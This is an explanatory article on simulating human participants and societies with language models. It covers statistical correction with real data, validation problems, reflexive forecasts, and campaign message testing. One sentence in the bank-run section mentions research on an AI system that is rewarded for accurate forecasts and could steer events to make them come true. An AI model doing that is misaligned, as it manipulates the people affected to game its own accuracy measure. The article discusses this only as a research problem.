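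To validate a screening tool, a researcher needs to compare its rankings with human results for interventions of the same kind. Testing a few low-ranked ideas chosen at random also helps show whether the tool rejects good ones. Hullman and colleagues suggest that laboratories should routinely report both how they used simulation and the human results that followed.

The same approach could help researchers decide which old findings to replicate. A published effect that does not appear in simulation may be fragile, although a model trained on the original paper may reproduce the effect even if it is fragile.

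### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

A researcher can also put simulated answers into the final estimate without letting the model's bias in. The method, known as prediction-powered inference, needs some real participants and a simulated answer for each of them, as well as simulated answers for many more people from the same population:

estimate = *H* − λ × (*S*₁ − *S*₂)

*H* is the average human answer, *S*₁ is the average simulated answer for those same people, and *S*₂ is the average simulated answer for everyone else. The researcher chooses λ to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the simulated answers don't help predict the human answers, λ is zero and the estimate uses only the human answers.

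Suppose 44% of 200 real people say yes to a question. The model predicts 58% when given the same 200 people's profiles and 55% when given 10,000 more. With λ = 1, the estimate is 44 − (58 − 55) = 41%. The model is about 14 points too high, but this error is in both predictions and cancels out. The three-point difference between the predictions suggests that the 200 people happened to be slightly more inclined to say yes than the population, so the estimate is lower than 44%. With λ = 0.5, the estimate would be 42.5%.

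The estimate is unbiased, apart from small errors in setting λ, because *S*₁ and *S*₂ have the same expected value, however wrong the model is. A bad model just makes the correction useless. With an unlimited supply of simulated answers and the best λ, *n* real people are worth

*n* ÷ (1 − *r*²)

people, where *r* is the correlation between people's answers and the simulated ones.

| Correlation | 200 real people plus unlimited simulated answers are worth |
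|---|---|
| 0.2 | 208 people |
| 0.35 | 228 people |
| 0.64 | 339 people |
| 0.9 | 1,053 people |

The Columbia twins averaged about 0.2 on new studies. At that level, adding eight billion simulated answers would help as much as adding eight participants. The Stanford twins scored 0.64 on a familiar survey, which would meaningfully reduce the number of participants needed if they could match it on a new study.

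Gains so far have been modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that added 100,000 simulated decisions to 10,000 human ones. The result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions, so about 80 simulated decisions added as much precision as one human decision. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, by a version of the formula that allows for the limited number of simulated answers. In two large social surveys, the gain was at most 14%.

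For an experiment, the researcher can apply the correction separately to the treatment and control groups, then subtract one result from the other. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data in social science experiments* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) works out when several versions of the method improve precision, and provides software that divides a budget between real participants and simulated answers.

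*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) uses a language model's predictions about a trial's participants to account for some of the differences between them, which makes the estimate of the treatment's effect more precise. The estimate stays unbiased only if the predictions are independent of who received the treatment. A model that had already seen the trial's results could violate this condition. The researchers acknowledge that this may be true of the ready-made model they used, but they present evidence against it.

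Every study that uses this approach includes human answers against which researchers can check the model's. The real participants must come from the same population as the simulated ones, the model must not have trained on their answers, and there must be enough of them to measure the bias reliably. Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has recruited that many people would be just as happy with their answers alone. Given gains of 13 or 14%, many probably would be.

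### Replacing participants

Replacing human participants entirely requires much stronger evidence, because a model that is accurate overall can still produce misleading results. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, but an analysis based on its labels was off by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 40% of the time, instead of 95%. This happens when a model's mistakes are related to the comparison the researcher is making, for example if it slightly overestimates donations by one party's supporters and underestimates the other's.

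To replace participants safely, a researcher would need to know that the model hasn't trained on the study's materials and that its errors are unrelated to everything in the analysis. The researcher can be sure of the second condition only by running the study on people, which removes the need for the simulation. Digital twins have the same problem because they don't yet reproduce the views of the people they represent, as Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*.

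The problem has a partial solution for narrow families of experiments. A researcher could list every version of an economic game, varying the number of players and the amounts of money, and run a random selection of versions on people. The researcher would then use some of the results to choose the best prompt and the rest to measure its accuracy. Because the selection was random, that accuracy should hold for the rest of the list, with a calculable margin of error, but it would be no evidence of accuracy on a different game.

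*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) measures a language model's value, once human data exists, by the number of human answers an ordinary statistical model must train on to predict as well. The paper extends the measure to treatment effects, such as how free health insurance changes the number of visits to a doctor. If 50 human answers were enough to match the language model, a researcher would have little reason to trust the simulation over a modest human study.

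### Risks to research

Some critics use the term theory leakage for findings that a model has memorised. These are a particular problem when they are wrong, because the simulation then seems to confirm them independently. According to Hullman and colleagues, a review of 53 studies that compared models with people found only one, by Hewitt and colleagues, that tested a model on new scenarios and compared its predictions with human forecasts of the same results.

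The check by publication date also requires new experiments for each new model, because experiments that were unpublished when GPT-4's training ended may be in the training data of every model released since. Researchers could use models with public training data, but companies typically don't disclose the training data of the largest commercial models, which Hullman and colleagues say imitate people best. Bickley adds that companies can change or retire these models without notice, which can make a simulated study impossible to repeat.

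Models' answers also tend to vary less than people's. On the SocSci210 test studies, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's answers was 0.154 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.192 for people. This narrower spread alone would inflate standardised effects by about 25%, and it also makes chance differences look significant. Training on human answers can correct the overall spread, and one of the models trained on SocSci210 reached 0.195. But it reduced the gap between the demographic groups it matched best and worst by only about 11%.

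Simulated answers can have the right overall spread and still caricature particular groups. Hullman and colleagues describe research in which a model, told to answer as a member of a group, gave answers closer to what outsiders expect of that group than to what its members say. A researcher studying conservatives who favour immigration might find that the simulated ones don't consistently hold that view.

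The low cost of simulation also makes it easy to run many versions of a study and report only the most interesting result. Someone running a simulated study has to choose a model, the wording of the prompt, how much detail to include in each profile and how random the answers should be. Five models, four prompts, three kinds of profile and three levels of randomness give 180 versions of the same study. If a treatment does nothing and each version has a 5% chance of showing an effect, 20 independent versions have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Versions of a simulation aren't fully independent, but a researcher could run all 180 in a morning. Running that many with human participants would be far too expensive.

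Even an honest choice can change the result. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested a related use of language models, grading real pupils' essays from a trial of a literacy programme. The programme's measured effect was 0.44 with human graders, but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 across eight models. Researchers can guard against selective reporting by publishing their settings before they run the simulation and by showing the results for the other reasonable settings. These steps wouldn't have helped with Li and Ji's prompts, where the sensible rule of choosing the most realistic prompt led to worse estimates of the effects.

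Simulation could also narrow what social scientists study. Models are better suited to predicting reactions to a written message than to a tone of voice or a gesture, so research might shift towards questions that fit in a prompt. Hullman and colleagues compare this to cheap online surveys, which made some experiments much easier and may have drawn attention away from other kinds.

### The supporters' case

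In *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), Anthis, Liu and colleagues, including Simile's Michael Bernstein, argue that researchers should develop simulation further despite its faults. They point to models trained on human behaviour, such as Centaur, which learned from 160 psychology experiments. They also question what baseline the Stanford twins' 85% should be compared with.

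In Stanford HAI's *Social Science Moves In Silico*, Anthis said that another year of work could bring substantial improvements, and that because society is changing so quickly, "we need social science tools like simulations that can keep pace". Since then, training models on SocSci210 has clearly improved how well they match people's answers. The evidence that it improves predictions of experimental effects is weaker, and a model trained on past experiments may also be less accurate where attitudes have since changed.

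Supporters have a stronger case when they compare simulation with what researchers do now. Before a large study, a team often relies on its own guesses or a small pilot. If a treatment shifts answers by a fifth of a standard deviation, which is typical of the smaller effects in social science, a pilot with 50 people in each group gets the direction wrong about 16% of the time. Kolluri and colleagues report that in earlier tests, simulations got the direction of significant effects wrong 10 to 32% of the time. Those effects were probably larger and therefore easier to predict, but simulation costs very little, and researchers can still run the pilot.

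For an important decision, running a bigger pilot is still better than simulating more participants. A pilot with 200 people in each group would get the direction of the effect wrong only about 2% of the time. Quadrupling the number of simulated participants would not change the model's bias.

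## The objection that societies react to forecasts about themselves

People can learn what others say or predict about them and change their behaviour in response, which social scientists call reflexivity. Voters see polls, depositors hear that a bank is in trouble, and governments study what other governments are likely to do. Participants in an experiment on political messages, by contrast, aren't told how the researchers expect them to respond. If people's reactions to a forecast change the outcome, even a perfect simulation of everyone alive could produce a forecast that stops being true once Simile publishes it.

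In *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, Petter Törnberg and Justus Uitermark (2026) use reflexivity to argue against "social physics", the hope of finding laws of society like the laws of nature. Törnberg studies AI and politics and Uitermark studies cities, both at the University of Amsterdam. They trace the hope to the French philosopher Auguste Comte and say each new method has revived it, from the statistics of the 1960s to the digital data of the 2000s. They cite Smallville in their account of the latest revival.

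### Two meanings of "complex"

Törnberg and Uitermark begin by observing that people mean two different things when they call society complex. Researchers who study complex systems mean emergence, as in a flock of birds or on Schelling's checkerboard. The parts can be simple, which is why a computer can model them. Anthropologists call something complex when its meaning is ambiguous and keeps changing, so that no single description captures it. For example, a camera can count the people queuing outside a bank, but they could be there out of panic, in protest or to collect their pensions, and what passers-by do depends on which reason they assume.

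The essay then argues that society is complex in the anthropologists' sense at every level. Nations, markets and religions consist of shared meaning and would disappear if people stopped believing in them. People can also notice any pattern in their own behaviour, including one discovered by a social scientist, and stop following it. The parts of a physical system cannot do this. Törnberg and Uitermark conclude that there can be no social laws in the strong sense.

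The objection rules out social laws if a law has to hold whatever people know about it. It is much less damaging to ordinary forecasting, because people keep to many patterns that they could abandon. Everyone knows when rush hour is, yet it persists because schools and employers set the times. Drivers in Britain keep left because they expect other drivers to. A simulation of one year only needs patterns that last a year, so the force of the objection depends on how strongly people react to a particular forecast, which researchers can measure.

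The essay's other evidence is the poor record of social physics, which has produced nothing like Newton's laws in the two centuries since Comte. That record should make anyone cautious about Park's timetable, but it could also reflect a lack of data about what people do, which Simile says it is fixing.

### Agents that can read the news

Törnberg and Uitermark concede that language-model agents bring meaning into simulation and may go some way towards modelling reflexivity. Unlike the pieces in Schelling's model, which had no concept of a neighbourhood, these agents can discuss a social norm, dispute it, reinterpret it and persuade one another. An agent that can read a news story can also read a forecast about itself, so a researcher can publish a forecast inside the simulation and observe how the agents respond.

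According to the essay, the agents don't bring power, institutions or inequality to the simulation. A simulation in which everything emerges from individuals talking to each other tends to make the outcome look natural, even when laws and property produced it. Depositors in a bank run, for example, can withdraw their money but have no say in which banks the central bank rescues. This makes Park's plan harder but not impossible. Simile could add a central bank to its simulation, but somebody would have to specify what it may do and how it responds to pressure from ministers, because a million life stories from depositors wouldn't supply that information.

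The essay also objects that simulation offers a view "from the control room" and turns political questions into technical ones. For example, a government that asks a simulation how to reduce protests gets a ranking of methods but no assessment of whether it should reduce them.

### Checking a whole society

Even if societies did not react to forecasts about themselves, researchers would struggle to show that a simulated society resembles a real one. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed how researchers had tried to show this. They searched the literature in March 2025 and identified 35 studies that aimed to reproduce human social behaviour with interacting language-model agents. The review leaves out Park's study of a thousand Americans because its agents do not interact with each other.

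Fifteen of the 35 studies relied only on subjective checks, such as asking people whether the agents' conversations seemed believable, and 22 used such checks as their main evidence. Some had a language model do the judging. About half of the studies made some objective comparison with outside evidence, but they often compared the wrong thing. Showing that agents write like real users does little to validate a simulation of how a social network's algorithm spreads posts. The researchers need to check whether the agents share what real users share. One person classified all the studies. The studies used models that are now old, so the counts describe the field's early years.

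Most of the studies also reported a single run. Larooij and Törnberg attribute this partly to cost. In their example, 100 agents each have ten interactions in each of 100 steps, which takes 100,000 calls to a language model and costs $5 with a cheap model or $100 with a better one. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten repeats of every combination, takes 1,000 runs and costs $5,000 or $100,000. (The review gives the second figure as half a million dollars, which doesn't follow from its own prices.) The same routine 1,000-run check on Park's $100 million simulation would cost $100 billion.

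Language models make validation harder in other ways too. Their choices are opaque and vary from run to run, they may repeat memorised findings, and they can behave erratically in situations unlike anything in their training data. The last problem matters most for Park, because his most ambitious questions concern events with few or no precedents. Larooij and Törnberg point out that researchers could justify older simulations either because they were simple enough to explain a mechanism or because they fit real data closely. Simulations with language models lack that simplicity, and most don't yet fit real data closely. Larooij and Törnberg suggest using them to develop ideas at an early stage, much as Törnberg and Uitermark recommend them as "tools for thinking".

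Newer work supports the review's main worry. *Bias Cascade* (2026) compares what models know about society with what happens when they simulate it. In 30 simulation tasks, the researchers changed one social factor, kept everything else the same, and checked the direction of the effect. The best model scored 0.847 when it only had to judge such effects, but 0.453 when its agents had to produce them. This somewhat eases the concern that agents merely act out textbook findings, since they often fail to. But it is a problem for Park's method, which needs agents to produce the right effect without being told what it is.

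The results can also depend on details that have nothing to do with society. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) notes that a model may treat the same fact differently when it is given as a count, a percentage or a story about a named person. A published forecast could take any of those forms. *Time to Close The Validation Gap in LLM Social Simulations* says the field has no agreed way to validate simulations of interacting agents and calls for shared benchmarks and open data. Another 2026 paper is titled *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*.

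### How a published forecast can still come true

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*. Correcting for the reaction seemed hopeless because it led to an endless regress, which Grunberg and Modigliani describe in *Reflexive Prediction*. The forecaster allows for people's reaction, people react to the adjusted forecast, and the forecaster has to adjust it again.

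In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani answered this objection for prices, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon answered it for elections. They distinguished what would happen if a forecast stayed private from what would happen if it were published, and asked whether a published forecast could still be right.

Suppose that 60% of voters would support a candidate if nobody published a forecast. Some of them lose interest when she seems sure to win, or feel sorry for her opponent. If a newspaper publishes a forecast *p*, her actual support is

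support = 0.60 − 0.5 × (*p* − 0.5)

Publishing the true private figure of 60% produces 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.10 = 55%, so the forecast is wrong by five points. But the newspaper can look for a forecast that equals the support it produces:

*p* = 0.60 − 0.5 × (*p* − 0.5), which gives 1.5*p* = 0.85 and *p* = 56.7%

If the newspaper publishes 56.7%, voters react and 56.7% of them support her.

Such a number always exists if the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a pencil and a square. The forecast runs along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both from 0 to 100%, and a diagonal marks the points where the two are equal. A line showing the outcome for every forecast must run from the left edge to the right edge, and nobody can draw it without touching the diagonal unless they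 lift the pencil or leave the square. The forecast comes true wherever the line touches the diagonal.

The regress also does not have to go on forever. In the example, successive corrections take the forecast from 60% to 55%, 57.5%, 56.25% and 56.9%, closing in on 56.7%. If voters reacted three times as strongly, a forecast of 54% would come true, but the newspaper would have to find it another way. Successive corrections would take the forecast from 60% to 45%, 67.5% and 33.75%, further from 54% each time.

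This result answers part of Törnberg and Uitermark's case. They write that the feedback between knowledge and action is not a complication researchers will eventually model out, but in this example one line of algebra does so. According to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023), the result also prepared the way for the theory of rational expectations in economics, although both Modigliani and Simon disliked that theory.

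### What the forecaster has to know

The theorem shows only that a correct forecast exists. To find it, the newspaper has to know how voters will react, including how much they believe the newspaper. Palacio-Vera (2023) notes in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that there is a different correct forecast for every degree of belief, so forecasters may never find the right one.

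Language-model agents could help researchers find a forecast that stays accurate after it is published. A researcher could run a simulated election several times, show the agents a different forecast each time, and look for one that matches the outcome. But this relies on the agents reacting to the forecast as real voters would. That reaction is a treatment effect, and simulations often get treatment effects wrong. The table shows what would happen in the example if the simulation got every voter's private opinion right and only the reaction to the forecast wrong.

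| Reaction in the simulation | Published forecast | Actual support | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 55.0% | 5.0 points |
| Correct | 56.7% | 56.7% | 0 |
| Twice as strong as the real one | 55.0% | 57.5% | 2.5 points |
| Five times as strong | 52.9% | 58.6% | 5.7 points |
| Right strength, wrong direction | 70.0% | 50.0% | 20.0 points |

A simulation that doubles the reaction, as GPT-4 roughly did with experimental effects, would still halve the newspaper's error. One that exaggerates it fivefold, as the Stanford twins roughly did in their experiments, would produce a larger error than ignoring the reaction. Larooij and Törnberg's review describes a simulation of Reddit in which agents followed other users' early likes and dislikes more than people do, which is a reason to expect exaggeration.

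Getting the direction wrong is much worse, and the direction is hard to know in advance. The example assumes an underdog effect, in which voters move away from the leader. In a survey experiment, *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* found the opposite, a bandwagon effect, and no sign that voters rallied to losing parties. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues attribute the bandwagon effect to mental shortcuts and the underdog effect to a concern for fairness. They say that researchers disagree about how strong each effect is.

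Reactions can also change abruptly. Suppose a tenth of the electorate deserts the candidate if a forecast puts her at 55% or more. She then gets 60% of the vote after any forecast below 55% and 50% after any other, so no forecast comes true. *Epistemic Limits* mentions critics who think real reactions are so rarely continuous that the 1954 result hardly ever applies. In a letter to *Times Higher Education*, the cosmologist John Barrow objected that the theorem can't apply to choices at all, because a person votes one way or the other, with nothing in between.

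Barrow's point is mathematically correct but makes little practical difference in a large electorate. Among a million voters, one person changing sides moves the result by a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. If some voters desert the candidate when the forecast reaches 52%, others at 54% and others at 57%, the total changes almost smoothly. This smoothness depends on differences between people, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) confirms that agents are usually too alike. Simulated voters could all change their minds at the same forecast, producing a jump that wouldn't occur among real voters.

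Economists have found other cases where no correct forecast exists. Jordan (1980) showed in *On the predictability of economic events* that this can happen even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecast draws on a very narrow class of data.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* is the best modern answer to both problems. Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can learn to make calibrated forecasts without knowing how people will react to them, even if a small change in the forecast can sharply change the reaction. Calibrated forecasts match outcomes on average, so events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The forecaster publishes many forecasts, observes what follows each one, and arrives at a rule that chooses forecasts partly at random.

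Calibration is a low standard. In the example with the jump, the newspaper could publish 55% half of the time and slightly less the other half. Forecasts and outcomes would both average 55%, but every forecast would be wrong by about five points. Perdomo shows that a forecast can be perfectly calibrated while explaining none of the variation in what happens. The method also needs many rounds, because the limit it guarantees on its error falls only with the square root of the number of rounds, and people have to react in the same way throughout. A hospital that makes forecasts about thousands of patients could use it, but someone forecasting the collapse of a particular democracy could not, because the event doesn't repeat often enough.

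### Several true forecasts, rival forecasters and secrecy

A bank run has a further difficulty, that very different forecasts can all come true. Suppose that 5% of depositors withdraw their money whatever happens and 5% never do. The rest react to the forecast of how many will withdraw. None of them withdraws if it is below 20%, all of them do if it is above 60%, and the share rises steadily in between. A forecast of 5% then comes true, and so does one of 95%. (So does 32%, though a slightly higher or lower forecast would miss.)

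A forecaster that cares only about accuracy has no reason to prefer the calm forecast to the one that destroys the bank. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which means forecasting well under present conditions, from steering, which means pushing people into a state where the forecast is right. In a bank run, publishing any forecast is steering. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, discuss the same problem for an AI system that is rewarded for accurate forecasts and can influence events with them.

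Even the simple election is harder to forecast when there are rival forecasters. Suppose voters respond to the average of two newspapers' forecasts, and one naively publishes 60%. Then 56.7% is no longer an accurate forecast for the other to publish, because actual support would be 55.8%. To be accurate, it has to publish 56.0%, and it can't work that out without knowing its rival's number. Simile would have the same problem if Aaru or a government published its own simulation.

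People can't react directly to a forecast they never see, and most of Simile's present work is secret in this sense. CVS's patients never learn their twins' answers about refills, so reflexivity is no reason to doubt the result. Secrecy becomes less effective once the customer acts on the forecast. If a regulator quietly moves cash to a bank, depositors may notice and infer that the bank is in trouble. Outsiders also can't check a secret forecast, although Simile could deposit it with a third party and publish it after the event.

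### Park's physics, psychohistory and painting

Park also talks about "social physics", but he means something more modest than Comte did. He told Latent Space that a language model needs further training when it has to learn the "underlying physics" of the world it operates in. Here, social physics means regularities in how people respond to things, such as a steady dislike of risk. These regularities don't have to hold forever or in every society, so Törnberg and Uitermark's argument against universal laws mostly doesn't apply to them. Their argument about meaning still does, because a model that has learned how people respond to a bank's reassurances may be wrong after the first bank has lied.

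Psychohistory, the fictional science in Asimov's *Foundation* novels, is an awkward model for Park because it works only if the population doesn't know its predictions and so can't react to them. The scientists in the novels therefore keep their plan secret for centuries. Park's "CERN of human society" would presumably publish its results, as the real CERN does, and people could then react to them. To meet psychohistory's condition, he would have to keep the results secret.

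Park trained as a painter, and his comparison of simulation to painting fits the critique much better. He told Latent Space that no painting is a perfect representation, and that a good one brings out what matters most about its subject. Törnberg and Uitermark would probably accept a simulation on those terms. But a simulation of eight billion people is an attempt to include everyone, not to select as a painter does. Customers also pay Simile for accuracy, and a portrait can be insightful without predicting what its subject will do.

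In the same passage, Park said he thinks of the world as a fractal, a shape whose parts resemble the whole, and that studying ordinary lives is therefore a way to understand society. This view conflicts with both of the essay's meanings of complexity and with Schelling's board, where mild preferences produced sharp separation.

### Bank runs, climate agreements and collapsing democracies

Of Park's three examples, bank runs are the most easily affected by a published forecast. Palacio-Vera uses them as the standard case of "trackers", people who do what they expect others to do. If a respected simulation forecast a run, it would probably cause one earlier than predicted. But a regulator usually needs to know how much cash or deposit insurance would prevent a run, rather than when one will happen, and it can study that privately, with evidence from past runs. Deposit insurance also relies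 on expectations about others, since depositors stay calm partly because they know that others have no reason to panic. A simulation could be useful here if its agents react to the insurance roughly as people do.

Climate cooperation is harder to forecast. Palacio-Vera also describes "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do. One kind cooperates only when a shared resource is in danger. If governments behave this way, a forecast that a climate treaty will succeed gives them a reason to relax, and a forecast of failure might make them act. With many small participants, the outcome can still stabilize. Drivers who avoid crowded roads are hermits too, and Palacio-Vera finds that when there are enough hermits and they learn from their mistakes, a correct forecast is possible even if the forecaster doesn't know how far people believe it. But a few governments account for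 most emissions, and when one of them leaves a treaty, the outcome changes abruptly. Simulating eight billion citizens would reveal little about how those governments bargain. *Predicting the scale limits* cites work in which gossip sustained cooperation among five or nine agents, and notes that in a large population the same pair may never meet again.

The critique most damages Park's hope of finding the signals that precede a democracy's collapse, because some people who read the results would want to defeat them. If a simulation found that closing newspapers is an early sign, a president with authoritarian plans could leave the newspapers open and have a friend buy them. Simon solved the problem of people responding to a number, but here the president also changes what the signal means. The outcome also depends on judges, generals and party leaders, whose power the essay says such models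 leave out, and on whether citizens still see the government as legitimate.

It would be very hard to tell whether such a simulation worked. Suppose it predicts a democracy's collapse, voters and courts respond, and the democracy survives. The warning may have been correct and saved the country, or the democracy may never have been in danger. Palacio-Vera describes the general problem that reactions can make a correct prediction fail and a false one come true. With opinion polls, researchers can show a forecast to a random half of the participants and compare the two groups, but they can't warn only half of a country that its democracy is about to collapse.

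## Testing persuasive messages on simulated people

People can react to a published forecast in ways that make it wrong. A campaign that simulates voters can keep the results private, so this is less likely to happen. American politicians could buy such simulations as early as 1960 from the Simulmatics Corporation in New York. Ed Greenfield, a Madison Avenue advertising man, founded the company in 1959. Jill Lepore's history *IF THEN* (2020) lists John F. Kennedy's presidential campaign, the *New York Times* and the Department of Defense among the clients of its "People Machine".

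### 480 kinds of voter

Ithiel de Sola Pool and Robert Abelson, two of the company's social scientists, explained their method in *The Simulmatics Project* (1961). They gathered about 65 old opinion polls, with more than 100,000 interviews, and sorted the respondents into 480 types by region, size of town, sex, race, social status, party and religion. One type was white, Catholic, lower-income Democratic women in eastern cities. For each type, the computer stored the balance of opinion on 52 subjects. To estimate a state's vote, the program worked out how many people of each type lived there and added up their likely votes.

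In August 1960 the company simulated an election in which Kennedy's Catholicism became the main issue. In the simulation, Protestant Republicans voted as they had in 1956. Kennedy lost the Protestant Democrats who seemed unwilling to vote for a Catholic, and gained some Catholic Republicans. *Election Simulation* (1965) notes that using 1956, the year of Eisenhower's landslide, as the starting point built in some attraction to Nixon.

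The simulation suggested that Kennedy had already lost most of the votes he would lose over his religion. A bitter public argument about it would drive away a few more Protestants but win over Catholics and members of other minorities who resented the prejudice. So the company advised him to confront the issue openly. In an earlier report, it had warned that Black voters in the North were drifting away from the Democrats and urged the party to take a strong position on civil rights.

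The forecast did well across the northern states, where the simulated and actual votes for Kennedy had a correlation of 0.82, although none of the data was more recent than October 1958. That correlation accounts for about two-thirds of the variation between states. But it doesn't show that the advice was right, because the advice was about how the result would differ if Kennedy spoke openly. He did speak, to Protestant ministers in Houston in September, and he won the popular vote by 112,827 votes out of more than 68 million. With a margin that small, almost anything that helped him could have decided the election, and we can't know what the result would have been without the speech.

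It's also doubtful that the reports changed Kennedy's mind. When *Harper's* magazine publicised the machine in January 1961, his press secretary, Pierre Salinger, denied that the campaign had used it. Pool and Abelson said the campaign's strategy mostly matched their advice, but conceded that other advisers had recommended the same things. In 1964 the writer Irving Kristol dismissed Simulmatics as "a struggling little company", as quoted by the blog (Roughly) Daily, and it closed in 1970. Lepore nevertheless regards it as an ancestor of today's data companies. Michael Kramer's *History Does Not Compute*, a review of her book, repeats her description of the company as "Cold War America's Cambridge Analytica". Her case is stronger for the company's idea than for its effect on the election, because Simulmatics had worked out what a campaign would want from a simulated public decades before anyone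 had the data or computers to supply it.

### Choosing the best of a hundred messages

A campaign today can replace the 480 types with language-model agents and test as many messages as it likes. A language model can write a hundred versions of an advertisement, and the campaign can show each one to simulated voters and send the version they like best to real voters. If the campaign measures how the real voters respond, it can use the results to improve the simulator before the next round.

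How much this gains depends on how much the messages really differ and on how well the simulator ranks them. If predictions and true effects follow bell curves, then for 100 messages

expected gain = 2.5 × *r* × *σ*

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the true effects and *r* is the correlation between the predicted effects and the true ones. The 2.5 comes from the number of messages, because the highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The simulator's favourite therefore appears to be 2.5 standard deviations better than a typical message, but only a fraction *r* of that lead is real.

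Suppose the true effects vary by 1 percentage point. A message chosen using a simulator with a correlation of 0.3 then beats one picked at random by 0.75 points, and a correlation of 0.85 raises the gain to 2.1 points. Writing more messages helps surprisingly little, because even 10,000 of them raise the 2.5 in the formula only to about 3.9.

The effects of real advertisements often vary by less than a point. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns ran on a testing platform called Swayable. The experiments included 617 advertisements and more than 500,000 respondents. In the table, the spread for 2018 is the corrected figure from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, and the last two columns are calculated with the formula.

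| Elections | Average effect of an ad on vote choice | Spread of true effects | Gain if *r* = 0.85 | Gain if the simulator's errors have a spread of 3.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below presidential level | 2.3 points | 1.4 points | 3.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 2020, below presidential level | 1.2 points | 0.5 points | 1.1 points | 0.2 points |
| 2020, presidential | 0.8 points | 0.3 points | 0.6 points | 0.07 points |

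The last column is more realistic. GPT-4's correlation of 0.85 came from social science experiments that differed widely. Errors with a spread of 3.1 points are compatible with that correlation, but the same errors would reduce it to 0.31 for messages that vary by only 1 point and to about 0.1 for the presidential advertisements.

The survey measured these effects right after people watched the advertisement. According to the errata, they are roughly 100 times the effects in the field, so a gain of 1.1 points would become about one extra vote for every 10,000 people reached. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues calculate that an effect this small can still decide a close election when millions see the advertisement, and that campaigns should often spend more than 10% of their media budget on experiments.

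Simulation therefore has to beat experiments with real people. Suppose again that the true effects vary by 1 point, the race is close, and a campaign can afford to survey 25,000 people. The campaign shows each person one message and compares how many people support the candidate after each one.

| How the campaign chooses | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Simulator with *r* = 0.3, no survey | 0.75 points |
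| Survey covering all 100 messages, 250 people each | 0.75 points |
| Survey of ten messages picked at random, 2,500 people each | 1.1 points |
| Survey of the simulator's ten favourites, 2,500 people each | 1.5 points |

Even a weak simulator does as well as the survey spread over all 100 messages, and it costs little. But a campaign that surveys only ten messages properly does better than either, and using the simulator to pick those ten adds nearly half a point.

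Without a simulator, campaigns would mostly pick the ten by experience, which seems to help little. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) describes a study in which people who work for campaigns, pollsters and advocacy groups predicted the effects of 172 messages about 21 political issues no better than laypeople did. Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues tested popular theories, such as that negative or emotional advertisements work better, and found that what worked changed from one election to the next, which is also a problem for a simulator trained on past elections.

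### Simulated audiences against real ones

The best direct test of this kind of selection comes from news headlines rather than politics. Between 2013 and 2015 the website Upworthy showed different headlines for the same article to random groups of readers and recorded their clicks. Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, took 2,892 pairs in which one headline clearly won and tested which methods could identify it.

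| Method | Winners identified |
|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small model, asked which headline it would click | 53.7% |
| Simple classifier that counts words, trained on earlier tests | 69.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked once | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B after training on readers' clicks | 86.5% |

Training on what readers did made a small model much better at predicting which headlines they would click than a large model that had only been asked how they would react. This supports Park's emphasis on records of behaviour. Before training, the small model tended to pick headlines that were questions, which got fewer clicks. In one pair, the first headline was a question about why nobody calls Batman crazy, and the second was a plain statement about a superhero with a mental illness. Both untrained models picked the question, but readers clicked the statement more than four times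 as often.

Simulating many different readers did not measurably improve accuracy. On 600 of the pairs, a weighted mixture of simulated personas identified 71.0% of the winners, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 70.2% that Opus got by answering once. Jung and An also cite a study of the same archive in which a panel of ten personas ranked headlines less accurately than a single prompt about a generic reader. A simulated population may therefore be unnecessary for choosing one message for everybody.

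The 86.5% also comes from a fairly easy test. All the pairs had a clear winner, and the training data came from the same website in the preceding months. When the trained models had to pick the best of all an article's headlines (about four on average), they were right less than half the time. Training on behaviour also improved predictions of likes on short videos, but no method that used only text was much better than chance at predicting how long people would watch. A campaign would probably need its own archive of experiments, and the candidates with the largest archives are usually those who can already afford to test.

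Simulated people can also respond to persuasion that doesn't work on real ones. In *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) tried to persuade people to use less plastic and act on climate change. They used fixed texts, ordinary chatbots and personalised chatbots, with appeals to morality, to the participant's future self or to practical steps. About 1,200 Americans took part, alongside 1,200 agents built from those Americans' data and 1,200 invented characters. The agents and the invented characters changed their positions significantly, while the humans barely changed theirs. The agents came closer to the human results than the invented characters did, but still exaggerated the effects. If no message works on real people, the true effects are all close to zero, and the message that does best in simulation is no better than the rest.

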